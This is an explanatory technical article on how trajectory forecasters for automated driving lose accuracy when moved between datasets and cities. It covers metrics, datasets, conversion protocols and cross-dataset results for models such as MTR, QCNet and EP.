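# Trajectory forecasters for automated driving in new datasets and new cities: loss of accuracy and the reliability of their uncertainty

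## What trajectory forecasters predict and what changes between places

A trajectory forecaster is a model that predicts where the road users around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these predictions because it cannot change speed instantly, and because late braking or swerving is uncomfortable or dangerous for the people inside, as Malinin, Gal and colleagues note in *Shifts* (2021). Most current forecasters are neural networks that learn from traffic recorded in a few places. Running a test fleet in a new location is expensive, so most companies test on a limited number of routes while they develop the technology. The forecaster receives data from unfamiliar roads and drivers only when the company expands its service.

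### From tracks to a plan

A forecaster usually works from tracks rather than camera images. Other software produces these tracks by detecting the road users near the vehicle and following each one over time. A track is a series of positions, usually with speed, heading and type of road user. *A Survey on Deep-Learning Approaches for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2021) defines the task formally. The input is the tracks of one target and its neighbours over a short observation period, called the history. Most forecasters also take a map of the lanes and their connections. The output is a set of K trajectories for the target, each a list of future positions up to a fixed horizon. The road user whose forecast counts towards the score is called the focal agent.

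K is usually more than one because the same past can lead to different futures. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. Its motion so far may not show which it will do. A forecaster therefore outputs several candidate trajectories, also called modes, each with a probability. *MotionLM* (2023), which treats forecasting as a form of language modelling, reports that the benchmark run by the robotaxi company Waymo requires six trajectories per target, each with a likelihood.

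The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's own path, uses these candidates to rule out paths that would lead to a collision. Suppose the car in that lane is coming towards an automated vehicle that is about to drive straight across the junction. In right-hand traffic, the oncoming car would cut across the automated vehicle's path if it turned left. The planner can slow the vehicle down early if the forecast includes a left turn with a 30% probability, but has no reason to if the forecast contains only "straight on".

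### Displacement errors, with a worked example

Let d₁, d₂, …, d_T be the distances in metres between the forecast and the true position at each of T future time steps. For a single candidate, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

FDE = d_T

With k candidates, minADE_k and minFDE_k are the smallest of these errors. A case is a miss if even the best candidate ends more than 2 m from the true end point, and the miss rate is the share of such cases. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, a benchmark that compares forecasters across datasets, use all of these with six candidates. They add a measure that takes the probabilities into account:

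brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the candidate closest to the truth.

For example, a car approaches a junction and then turns left. The forecaster outputs three candidate trajectories for the next three seconds, each with one position per second. Positions are in metres to the right and ahead of the car's current position, so (−9, 15) is 9 m to the left and 15 m ahead.

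| Time | True position | Straight on, p = 0.6 | Left turn, p = 0.3 | Right turn, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (0, 8) | (0, 9): 1 m off | (0, 8.5): 0.5 m off | (0, 8): 0 m off |
| 2 s | (−3, 14) | (0, 18): 5 m off | (−3, 15): 1 m off | (3, 14): 6 m off |
| 3 s | (−9, 15) | (0, 27): 15 m off | (−9, 16.5): 1.5 m off | (9, 15): 18 m off |
| ADE | | 7 m | 1 m | 8 m |
| FDE | | 15 m | 1.5 m | 18 m |

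The left-turn candidate is the closest, so minADE₃ is 1 m, minFDE₃ is 1.5 m, and the case is not a miss. The candidate's probability of 0.3 adds a penalty of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, which makes the brier-minFDE 1.99. If only the most probable candidate counted, the final error would be 15 m.

Scoring only the closest candidate is therefore lenient. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, found that minADE keeps improving as a forecaster outputs more candidates, regardless of the confidence it assigns to them. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, reproduce their dataset's leaderboard from December 2022, where the top entry had a minFDE of 1.36 m with six candidates and 4.61 m with one. Its brier-minFDE was 1.92, so the average penalty was 0.56, about what it would be if the best candidate always had a probability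 of one quarter. The penalty can never exceed 1, even for a forecaster that gives almost no probability to the future that actually happens. So if brier-minFDE rises by more than 1 from one city to another, the closest candidates must be further from the truth in the second city, however bad the probabilities are.

Benchmarks can define the same metric differently. In Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019), *Argoverse*, minADE is the ADE of the candidate with the best end point, whereas Ettinger and colleagues use the candidate with the lowest average error. Waymo's miss rule also differs from the 2 m rule. At eight seconds, it allows errors of up to 6 m along the direction of travel and 3 m across it for a vehicle that starts at 11 m/s or more, and half those distances for one that starts at 1.4 m/s or less. Miss rates from leaderboards that use different rules are therefore not comparable.

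A small displacement error also does not guarantee good driving. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) scored planners from 0 to 1 both on how closely their output matched a human driver's path and on how well they drove in simulation. A learned planner scored 0.90 for closeness and a rule-based one scored 0.30. But in the simulation where other road users replayed their recorded motion, the rule-based planner scored 0.73 and the learned planner 0.68.

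### Six datasets

Research on how forecasters perform in new places repeatedly uses six public datasets. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released nuScenes. The company Argo AI released Argoverse 1 and 2, Waymo released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), and the company Motional released nuPlan. The sixth dataset, Shifts, takes its vehicle data from the self-driving group of Yandex, a Russian technology company.

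| Dataset | Places | Size | History | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 s (5.5 h) | 2 s | 6 s |
| Argoverse 1 | Miami, Pittsburgh | 324,557 sequences of 5 s (320 h) | 2 s | 3 s |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s (763 h) | 5 s | 6 s |
| WOMD | Six US cities | About 104,000 segments of 20 s (574 h) | 1 s | 8 s |
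| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | 1,282 h | not fixed | not fixed |
| Shifts | Moscow, Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin, Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | 600,000 scenes of 10 s (1,667 h) | 5 s | 5 s |

nuPlan exists mainly to test planners and has no official forecasting split, so its users choose the history and horizon themselves.

For most of the datasets, the number of examples multiplied by their length matches the stated hours. The Argoverse 1 sequences, however, add up to about 451 hours, more than the 320 hours of driving they were cut from, so some of them must overlap in time. WOMD's 104,000 segments are the longer recordings. Forecasters train on about 1.1 million windows cut from them, each about nine seconds long, and many of these windows overlap. A count of examples therefore overstates the amount of independent driving. Hours can also mislead, because a dataset with more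 hours may cover much less road. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, a dataset from the company Lyft has 1,118 hours from a single 10 km stretch of road, while Argoverse 2 has 763 hours covering 2,220 km.

### What can differ between two places

Researchers use "shift" to mean any difference between the conditions a forecaster is trained in and those it is used in. Road layout can shift between cities. For example, most streets in Miami follow a north–south, east–west grid, unlike most in Pittsburgh. Lane width seems to matter less, at least between these two cities. Chang and colleagues measured averages of 3.84 m in Miami and 3.97 m in Pittsburgh, with a spread of about a metre within each city.

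The side of the road that traffic drives on changes more. nuScenes includes both Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and Singapore, where it drives on the left. Cars cross oncoming traffic when turning left in Boston and when turning right in Singapore, so the places where a forecaster has learned to expect cars to wait and give way in one city are mirrored in the other.

Driving habits are harder to identify in advance because lane maps don't record them. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston, a local custom about who goes first at left turns in Pittsburgh, and crowded pick-up points at casinos in Las Vegas. The mix of road users and manoeuvres also varies. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. Feng and colleagues found that straight driving makes up 54% to 68% of the trajectories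 in WOMD, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes, and that turns are about twice as common in WOMD as in the other two.

Weather can change within one city, and the datasets cover it unevenly. nuPlan leaves out night and heavy rain because both would have degraded its tracks, while Shifts spans three seasons and four kinds of weather.

Other shifts, such as differences in tracking noise, come from the recording process and would remain even if two companies drove the same streets on the same day. Software on board a vehicle must work in real time and can use only past frames. The "offboard" software behind WOMD processes whole recordings afterwards, including later frames, and Ettinger and colleagues found its accuracy similar to that of human labellers. nuPlan uses the same approach, while both Argoverse datasets use onboard tracks. A forecaster trained on the cleaner offboard tracks will get noisier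 ones once it runs in a car, even in the city where its training data was recorded. Karnchanachari and colleagues estimated the effect by adding noise of realistic size to the detections in nuPlan, which lowered a learned planner's score in simulation from 0.67 to 0.64. That drop is small, but random noise of this kind does not reproduce lost or broken tracks, which may well do more harm.

Map conventions vary as well, for instance in how densely the points along a lane lie and in whether the map includes traffic lights.

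The least visible difference between datasets is probably how their makers chose scenes. Most driving is uneventful, so several teams searched their recordings for difficult moments. For Argoverse 1, Chang and colleagues went through 1,006 hours of driving and kept the 320 hours in which they found vehicles at intersections, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic. Wilson and colleagues scored every track on features such as sharp turns, complex road geometry and crowded surroundings, then chose the highest scorer as the focal agent. Ettinger and colleagues looked for pairs of road users that affect one another, as in merges and unprotected turns. According to Wilson and colleagues' comparison of the datasets, the makers of Shifts did no such search. Two datasets recorded in the same city could therefore differ in difficulty.

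Changing the dataset is different from changing the city, because two datasets can cover the same city. Boston and Singapore appear in both nuScenes and nuPlan, and Miami and Pittsburgh appear in both versions of Argoverse. A forecaster may do worse on a second dataset because of new streets, or because of new sensors and a harder selection of scenes on streets it was trained on.

### Why a leaderboard score is weak evidence about a new city

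Leaderboards rank forecasters on test data whose true futures the organisers withhold, which prevents cheating, but the test data still come from the same recording campaign as the training data. Argoverse 2 splits its scenarios at random into 200,000 for training and 25,000 each for validation and testing, and Wilson and colleagues note that many of them may take place at the same intersection. WOMD assigns recordings to splits by a code computed from the date and the vehicle, so one car's recordings from one day stay together, but recordings of the same junction on another day can end up in a different split. Argoverse 1 is stricter and sets aside about an eighth of each city for validation and a quarter for testing. Its test streets are new to the forecaster, but the cities, sensors, map conventions and selection rule are the same as in the training data.

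A good score on any of these tests shows only that a forecaster predicts well at new moments, or at best on new streets, under familiar conditions, because every shift described above stays close to zero. The ranking may not hold in another city either, since the six Argoverse 2 entries that Wilson and colleagues list are separated by narrow margins, with brier-minFDE between 1.92 and 2.16. Testing how a forecaster performs in a new city requires keeping a whole city or dataset out of training, as Malinin and colleagues did when they trained on Moscow and tested elsewhere.

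### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Some forecasting errors are unavoidable anywhere. If a driver waits at a T-junction without indicating, an observer cannot know whether the car will turn left or right, and more recordings of that junction would not settle it. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic or knowledge uncertainty, arises when the training data contained too few cases like the present one, and recordings from the new place would reduce it.

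The probabilities of the candidates mainly express data uncertainty. In the worked example, the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 described what this driver might do. Because they add up to 1, no probability is left for the case where every candidate is wrong. A forecaster trained only on right-hand traffic could, in Singapore, put every candidate on the wrong side of the road and still give one of them a probability of 0.9.

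Each forecast can carry an uncertainty score, a single number meant to warn of such cases so that the vehicle can drive more cautiously or ask a remote operator for help. Malinin and colleagues argue that the score should rise with the forecast's error, not merely with a change of place. A warning is needed whenever a forecast is poor, even on a familiar street, but not for an accurate forecast in an unfamiliar city. Anyone using a forecaster in a new city therefore needs to know how much accuracy it loses there and whether its uncertainty scores are higher when its errors are larger.

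## Putting two datasets into one form before testing

A forecaster built for Argoverse 2 takes in 50 past positions per road user, one every 0.1 s. The official WOMD task provides only 11, according to *Real-Time Motion Prediction via Heterogeneous Polyline Transformer with Relative Pose Encoding* (2023). Before testing a forecaster trained on one dataset on the other, researchers have to cut or extend the histories, match the maps and decide which road users' forecasts to score. Each of these decisions affects the measured error.

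Two published protocols make these decisions very differently. UniTraj, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, puts nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD into one form. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) aligns only Argoverse 2 and WOMD, using a protocol adapted from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024). Yao's dissertation, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives the fullest account of this second protocol.

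| | UniTraj | Argoverse 2–WOMD protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Centred on the focal agent | Left to each forecaster |
| Sampling rate | 10 Hz | 10 Hz |
| History | 2 s | 5 s |
| Scored horizon | 6 s | 4.1 s |
| Map elements | Lane centres, road lines, crosswalks, speed bumps, stop signs | Lane centres, crosswalks |
| Map point spacing | 0.5 m | As in each dataset |
| Focal agents | Vehicles that the dataset marks for prediction | One fully observed road user per scene, never the recording vehicle |
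| Training cases, Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 199,908 |
| Training cases, WOMD | 1,800,000 | 472,235 |

### Converting the files

The first obstacle is the file format, because WOMD comes as TFRecord files and Argoverse 2 as Apache Parquet. Several free tools handle this. *ScenarioNet* (2023) describes a traffic simulation platform that saves each scene as a nested dictionary in one file. It can convert WOMD, nuScenes and nuPlan, and Feng and colleagues added Argoverse 2. *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023) provides a single programming interface to the tracks and maps of many vehicle and pedestrian datasets. The Dronalize toolbox, from *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Bird's-Eye-View Datasets* (2024), combines standard preprocessing with exact definitions of the metrics. It began with drone recordings, but Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) used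 it in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* to convert 24 datasets, including those recorded from cars.

A conversion mistake can look like a loss of accuracy in a new place, so it is worth first training a known forecaster on the converted data in its official setting and comparing the result with the published one. Feng and colleagues did this with MTR, a forecaster that won Waymo's 2022 challenge. Their version had a minADE of 0.62 m on WOMD, against 0.60 m for the original, which is close enough to rule out a serious error.

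### Coordinates and time

The raw datasets give positions in a frame shared by the whole scene. UniTraj converts these to the focal agent's frame. This discards the absolute location and compass direction, which is probably an advantage, since a forecaster could otherwise memorise what cars do at particular coordinates. Yao and colleagues let the frame depend on the forecaster. Of their forecasters, Forecast-MAE also uses the focal agent's frame, while QCNet describes the surroundings separately from each road user's position.

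Both protocols work at 10 Hz. Feng and colleagues write that all their datasets have this rate, but *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) gives the labelling rate of nuScenes as 2 Hz. If so, at most one in five positions in a 10 Hz nuScenes track can come from a label, and the conversion has to fill in the rest. Filled-in positions are likely to be smoother than tracked ones, so a forecaster trained on them may not learn to handle jitter.

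Each recording lasts only a few seconds, so a longer history leaves a shorter horizon to predict. UniTraj cuts every track to 8 s and lets the user choose how to divide it between history and future. Feng and colleagues chose 2 s of history and 6 s of future, which is also the nuScenes setting. This split removes three of the five seconds of history in Argoverse 2 and the last two seconds of the horizon in WOMD. Yao and colleagues kept the full 5 s of history because the existing forecasters they used were designed for Argoverse 2. A WOMD scene lasts 9.1 s, so only 4.1 s remained to predict.

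Shortening forecasts to a common horizon removes the hardest seconds, because errors grow with time. On Argoverse 2, QCNet's minFDE₆ is 1.24 m at 6 s on the test split and 0.70 m at 4.1 s on the validation split. An error measured at 4.1 s is therefore not comparable with one measured at 6 s. Adding datasets usually shortens the common horizon further. Westny and colleagues, for example, score only 3 s, the limit set by the shortest of their 24 datasets.

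### Agent features and maps

UniTraj describes each road user by its position in two dimensions, velocity, heading and type, and computes acceleration from these. It drops the vertical position and bounding-box size that WOMD records. Without size, a lorry and a small car moving at the same speed look alike, although the lorry needs more room to turn. A car on a bridge can also seem to be on a collision course with a car on the road below, because their vertical positions are missing.

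The same features can be noisier in one dataset than in another. Yao estimated that, for a vehicle 20 m from the recording car, tracking noise produced a typical error in the measured distance of 6.2 cm in Argoverse 2 and 2.7 cm in WOMD. Neither protocol corrects for this difference, so any test between the two datasets partly measures how the forecaster handles noise.

Maps take more work to convert than tracks. According to Feng and colleagues, map points lie 0.2 to 2 m apart in Argoverse 2, about 0.5 m apart in WOMD and about 1 m apart in nuScenes. UniTraj places points every 0.5 m along straight lines between the originals and discards the map beyond 100 m from the focal agent. This equalises the spacing but adds no detail, so a bend drawn with points 2 m apart remains a series of 2 m straight segments. The 100 m limit also removes road that a fast car can reach, since a car at 25 m/s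 covers 150 m in six seconds.

Yao and colleagues instead give both datasets the same map information. WOMD has no lane boundaries inside junctions and doesn't label which lanes belong to a junction, so they removed both kinds of information from Argoverse 2 as well. Boundaries show, for instance, whether a line is dashed or double yellow, and hence where drivers may change lanes. Removing this information seems to have little effect on accuracy when a model is tested on the dataset it trained on. QCNet's errors on the Argoverse 2 test set barely changed when it trained without it, and Forecast-MAE had never used it. This check does not show whether the missing boundaries matter more in an unfamiliar place.

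The map points, however, kept their original spacing. Argoverse 2 can describe a straight lane by its two end points, while WOMD has points all along it. Training QCNet on the denser WOMD maps exhausted 192 GB of GPU memory, so the team had to limit the model to the 50 nearest road users and 80 nearest map elements. Yao later raised the limit on map elements to 150.

This difference in spacing may also favour EP, the team's own model. EP represents lanes as smooth curves (polynomials) rather than as lists of points, so a change in spacing hardly affects its input, while it fully affects the inputs of QCNet and Forecast-MAE. Some of EP's advantage on a new dataset could therefore come from a mismatch that UniTraj's resampling would have removed.

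### Choosing the focal agents

Argoverse 2 marks one road user per scene for prediction, called the focal agent, which is never the recording vehicle and stays in view of the sensors throughout. WOMD marks up to eight, which can include the recording vehicle, and some of them disappear from view. Feng and colleagues keep only the vehicles among the road users that each dataset marks, so pedestrians and cyclists are not scored.

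Yao and colleagues keep all types of road user but take only one from each WOMD scene, the first on the list that is fully observed and is not the recording vehicle. The list has no particular order, so the choice is effectively random among those that qualify. About 97% of the WOMD training scenes have at least one such road user, but taking one per scene keeps fewer than a quarter of the roughly 2.1 million marked tracks.

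Requiring full observation also changes which cases remain. Yao examined 5 s stretches of the marked WOMD tracks and found that 19% of the vehicle tracks and 32% of the pedestrian tracks included moments out of view. Road users that pass behind a parked van or reach the edge of the sensors' range therefore tend to drop out of the test, although an automated vehicle on the road would still have to predict their motion.

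The choice of focal agents determines how much larger one dataset is than the other. WOMD provides ten times as many training cases as Argoverse 2 in UniTraj, but only 2.4 times as many in the other protocol. A finding about the benefit of training on the larger dataset under one protocol may therefore not hold under the other.

### How a longer history can make the test easier

WOMD was built to favour road users that turn or change speed. In the original task, the forecaster receives 1.1 s of history and must predict the motion that follows. Extending the history to 5 s moves the start of the prediction 3.9 s later, when the manoeuvre for which the road user was chosen may already be over.

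Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s. It brakes two seconds into the recording, turns left between three and five seconds, and then drives straight at 8 m/s. A forecaster given the first 1.1 s as history has to predict the braking and the turn, whereas if it is given the first 5 s, its input includes both and it only has to continue a straight line.

Yao and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing each true path with motion at constant velocity over 4.1 s:

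d = R(p_end − p_start) / (4.1 · |v|)

Here p_start and p_end are the positions at the start and end of the 4.1 s, |v| is the speed at the start, and R rotates the axes so that the first one points along the road user's heading. A road user that keeps its speed and direction has d = (1, 0).

At 1.1 s, constant velocity would take the car in the example 41 m straight ahead. If the car ends up 25 m ahead and 8 m to the left instead, d is (0.61, 0.20). At 5 s, it continues for 32.8 m at 8 m/s, as constant velocity predicts, and d is (1, 0).

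Across the WOMD validation set, d varied more widely with 1.1 s of history than with 5 s, so the longer history left futures closer to constant velocity. How far this lowers a forecaster's error in metres is unclear, because d is only a rough measure of difficulty. A car following a gentle bend has a d far from (1, 0) even though the map makes its path easy to predict, and dividing by the speed produces extreme values for cars that have almost stopped.

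Futures in the altered WOMD are easier to predict than those in Argoverse 2, so the task gets easier for a forecaster trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on WOMD, and harder for one moved the other way. Yao and colleagues suggest that this, together with the difference in noise, may explain why their forecasters generalized less well from WOMD to Argoverse 2 than in the reverse direction.

UniTraj has a milder form of the same problem. Fitting 2 s of history and 6 s of future into a 9.1 s WOMD scene moves the moment of prediction from 1.1 s to somewhere between 2 and 3.1 s. WOMD was still harder than nuScenes and Argoverse 2 by Feng and colleagues' measure, Kalman difficulty. This is the final error when a linear Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that uses no information about roads or other traffic, extends the past motion. The error was below 10 m in about 24% of WOMD cases, compared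 with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues suspect that with 5 s of history, Argoverse 2 is harder than WOMD.

Shortening the Argoverse 2 history to its last 1.1 s would avoid this problem, because both datasets would keep their original moment of prediction and have at least 6 s of future after it. However, forecasters designed for Argoverse 2 would be at a disadvantage because they would lose 3.9 s of history. If a test requires lengthening the history instead, running a constant-velocity forecast on both datasets before and after the change shows how much the difficulty has changed.

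### Two yardsticks for the loss

Once both datasets have the same form, the loss of accuracy still depends on what the new error is compared with. Write E(S→T) for the error of a forecaster trained on source S and tested on target T. One yardstick is the same forecaster's error at home:

loss against source = E(S→T) − E(S→S)

The other is the error of a native model, a forecaster of the same design trained on the target's own data:

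loss against native = E(S→T) − E(T→T)

Yao and colleagues report the first kind of loss. Feng and colleagues mostly compare forecasters on the same target, which corresponds to the second kind, but their results include the numbers for both.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a forecaster trained in city A has a minFDE₆ of 1.00 m there and 1.05 m in city B, while a model trained in B has a minFDE₆ of 0.70 m in B. The forecaster's error in B is only 5% higher than in A, but 50% higher than that of the model trained in B. A company that looked only at the first figure might conclude that the forecaster is ready for B. Traffic in B is easier to predict, which hides most of the accuracy the forecaster loses by being trained elsewhere.

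The relation between the yardsticks is exact:

loss against source = loss against native + [E(T→T) − E(S→S)]

In the example, 0.05 = 0.35 + (0.70 − 1.00). The term in brackets is the difference between the two native errors, which reflects how hard each city is and how much training data each provides. The loss against source therefore combines the effect of moving the forecaster with a difference that would exist without the move. The same problem occurs in real tests. On WOMD, one version of EP had a minADE₁ 1.9% lower than on its source, Argoverse 2, but about 39% higher than the native model's.

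Comparing a forecaster with a native model, one trained on the target dataset, is better for judging how much the forecaster would gain from local data, but it has weaknesses. It requires a large set of recordings from the target, which a company entering a new city doesn't have. It also makes the gap look wider when the target dataset is large. In UniTraj, the native model for WOMD learns from 1.8 million cases and a forecaster trained on nuScenes has learned from 32,000, so part of the gap between them comes from the amount of training data. Feng and colleagues controlled for this in a second experiment by drawing 30,000 cases from each dataset.

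The native model must also train on the same task as the transferred model. In Yao's protocol, forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 learn to predict 6 s, while those trained on WOMD learn to predict only the 4.1 s that are scored. This gives the native model an advantage when both are tested on WOMD, so the 39% probably slightly overstates the loss of accuracy from changing datasets.

Neither yardstick shows whether the forecaster is good enough to drive with. That depends on the error itself, in metres, on the target.

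### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a cross-dataset result only if the report gives the following:

- **Data:** the version and split of each dataset, and the number of training and test cases left after filtering. Most such tests have to use the validation splits, since the official test futures are secret.
- **Time:** the sampling rate and any filled-in positions, the history, the horizon in training and in scoring, and the point in each original recording at which the prediction starts.
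- **Inputs:** the features of each road user, the map elements and their spacing, and any limit on distance or on the number of road users and map elements.
- **Focal agents:** their types, the selection rule, and whether they had to stay in view throughout.
- **Metric:** its exact definition and the number of candidate trajectories.
- **Difficulty:** the error of a constant-velocity or Kalman forecast on both datasets in their final form.
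- **Forecaster:** any change to its size, inputs or training settings, and its result in the official setting beside the published one.
- **Errors:** E(S→S), E(S→T) and E(T→T) in metres, not just a percentage, so that readers can compute the loss against either yardstick.

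## Measuring the loss of accuracy on another dataset

The most direct way to measure the loss is to train a forecaster on each dataset separately and test it on all of them. Feng and colleagues did this on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD with MTR (60.1 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and AutoBot (1.5 million). Each model used 2 s of history to predict six candidate trajectories for the next 6 s, for vehicles only.

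### Six transfers among three datasets

The table gives MTR's brier-minFDE. Bold figures belong to the native models.

| Trained on | Training cases | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | **2.86** | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | **2.08** | 4.68 |
| WOMD | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | **2.13** |

The native model has the lowest error in every column, but its lead varies widely. On WOMD, the nuScenes-trained model has about 3.5 times the native model's error (7.38 against 2.13) and misses 71% of the vehicles, against 22% for the native model. On nuScenes, the WOMD-trained model's error is only 8% higher than the native model's.

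Dividing by the native error in the same way for all three designs gives these ratios:

| Source → target | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → WOMD | 3.46 | 3.41 | 2.79 |
| Argoverse 2 → WOMD | 2.20 | 2.29 | 1.79 |
| nuScenes → Argoverse 2 | 2.16 | 1.97 | 1.78 |
| WOMD → Argoverse 2 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.29 |
| Argoverse 2 → nuScenes | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| WOMD → nuScenes | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

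The pair of datasets affects the loss of accuracy much more than the forecaster's design does. AutoBot trained on 30,000 scenes from a driving simulator had about four times the native error on nuScenes, so MTR loses almost as much accuracy moving from nuScenes to WOMD as AutoBot loses moving from simulated to real traffic.

The loss from WOMD to nuScenes is small mainly because the native model, trained on only 32,000 cases, is weak. Training MTR on all three datasets together reduced its error on nuScenes to 2.27. The WOMD-trained model's error is 37% higher than that, but only 8% higher than the native model's. The 8% difference is also not much larger than the variation between experiments. Feng and colleagues report a brier-minFDE of 3.36 for AutoBot trained and tested on nuScenes in one experiment and 3.55 in another, a gap of 6%.

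On WOMD, the native model has a much larger training set, which raises the ratio for models trained on any other dataset. With 30,000 training cases from each dataset, AutoBot's ratio for nuScenes → WOMD fell from 2.8 to 2.1.

Feng and colleagues conclude that WOMD is the best source, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes, and they attribute this to WOMD's size and variety. However, WOMD's first place rests on a narrow comparison, because WOMD and Argoverse 2 can only be compared as sources on a third dataset, which here is nuScenes. The WOMD-trained version did better there for all three designs, for example scoring 3.10 against 3.72 with MTR. Three datasets are still a small basis for a ranking, whereas the 24 that Westny and colleagues converted allow 552 transfers instead of six.

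### Misplaced candidates account for most of the loss

Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE shows how much of the loss comes from misplaced candidates and how much from their probabilities. For MTR on WOMD:

| MTR tested on WOMD | brier-minFDE | minFDE | Probability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 2.13 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Trained on nuScenes | 7.38 | 6.72 | 0.66 |
| Increase | 5.25 | 4.94 | 0.31 |

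Distance accounts for 94% of the increase, and for the same share when MTR is transferred from WOMD to Argoverse 2. On average, therefore, even the best of the six candidates ends far from the true position. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards would recover very little of the lost accuracy.

The subtraction also gives a quick check on published results, because the penalty cannot exceed 1. For AutoBot trained on nuScenes and tested on WOMD, it gives 6.89 − 5.85 = 1.04, which is impossible. The two figures probably come from different training runs. An error of this size hardly affects the comparison between datasets, but it makes AutoBot's penalties unreliable.

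### The best forecaster at home may not be the best elsewhere

When the training and test data come from the same dataset, AutoBot has the highest brier-minFDE of the three designs on every dataset. But it has the lowest in the four transfers to Argoverse 2 or WOMD. From WOMD to Argoverse 2, for example, AutoBot scores 3.23, Wayformer 3.60 and MTR 3.63. AutoBot also has the lowest minFDE in these four transfers, so the doubtful penalties do not explain the result. In the two transfers to nuScenes, it comes last.

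Yao and colleagues found a similar reversal in 2024 with forecasters trained on Argoverse 2. On Argoverse 2 itself, QCNet had a minADE₁ of 0.90 m and EP-Q, a version of their polynomial model, had 1.16 m. On WOMD, QCNet's minADE₁ was 1.32 m and EP-Q's was 1.14 m. With six candidates, however, QCNet remained slightly ahead on WOMD, at 0.52 m against 0.53 m. A company choosing a forecaster for a new city should therefore compare its options on data from outside the training dataset, using the number of candidates that its planner will receive.

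### Argoverse 2 and WOMD in both directions

The 2024 test covered only forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on WOMD. A year later, Yao and colleagues trained forecasters on WOMD and tested them on Argoverse 2, expecting the larger training set to make them more robust. They compared QCNet, Forecast-MAE and versions of EP that differ in how they learn from the other road users in a scene.

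Accuracy fell more in the reverse transfer. QCNet's minADE₆ rose from 0.344 m on WOMD to 0.695 m on Argoverse 2, an increase of 102%. In the original direction, it rose from 0.400 m to 0.516 m, or 29%. Part of the 102% increase came from the limit on QCNet's map elements. When Yao loosened this limit, the increase fell to 95%. Forecast-MAE and both main versions of EP also had larger percentage increases in minADE₆ when transferred from WOMD to Argoverse 2 than in the original direction.

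This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found WOMD to be the best source. But the two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Feng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| History and scored horizon | 2 s and 6 s | 5 s and 4.1 s |
| Focal agents | All marked vehicles | One fully observed road user per scene, of any type |
| WOMD training cases for each Argoverse 2 case | 10 | 2.4 |
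| Forecasters | MTR, Wayformer, AutoBot | QCNet, Forecast-MAE, EP |
| Third dataset to compare sources on | nuScenes | None |
| Main comparison | Other forecasters on the same target | The same forecaster at home |

The last row turns out to matter most. Both studies publish enough figures to compute the loss in minADE₆ against either yardstick:

| Forecaster | WOMD → Argoverse 2, against source | Argoverse 2 → WOMD, against source | WOMD → Argoverse 2, against native | Argoverse 2 → WOMD, against native |
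|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 92% | 104% | 76% | 122% |
| Wayformer | 128% | 94% | 74% | 154% |
| AutoBot | 58% | 68% | 35% | 96% |
| QCNet | 95% | 29% | 70% | 48% |
| Forecast-MAE | 87% | 70% | 65% | 92% |
| EP-Q | 70% | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| EP-F | 86% | 28% | 44% | 65% |

The first three rows use Feng and colleagues' errors at 6 s and the other four use Yao and colleagues' at 4.1 s, so only comparisons within a row are safe. When the loss is measured against the source, five of the seven forecasters lose more accuracy moving from WOMD to Argoverse 2 than in the opposite direction. When it is measured against the native model, six of the seven lose more moving from Argoverse 2 to WOMD. Even Wayformer, one of Feng and colleagues' forecasters, appears to support Yao and colleagues if the loss is measured the way Yao and colleagues measure it.

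EP-Q's native error, for example, is 1.37 times as large on Argoverse 2 (0.491 m) as on WOMD (0.359 m). For the same forecasts, changing the yardstick from source to native therefore divides the error ratio for WOMD → Argoverse 2 by 1.37, from 1.70 to 1.24, and multiplies the ratio for the opposite direction by 1.37, from 1.08 to 1.48.

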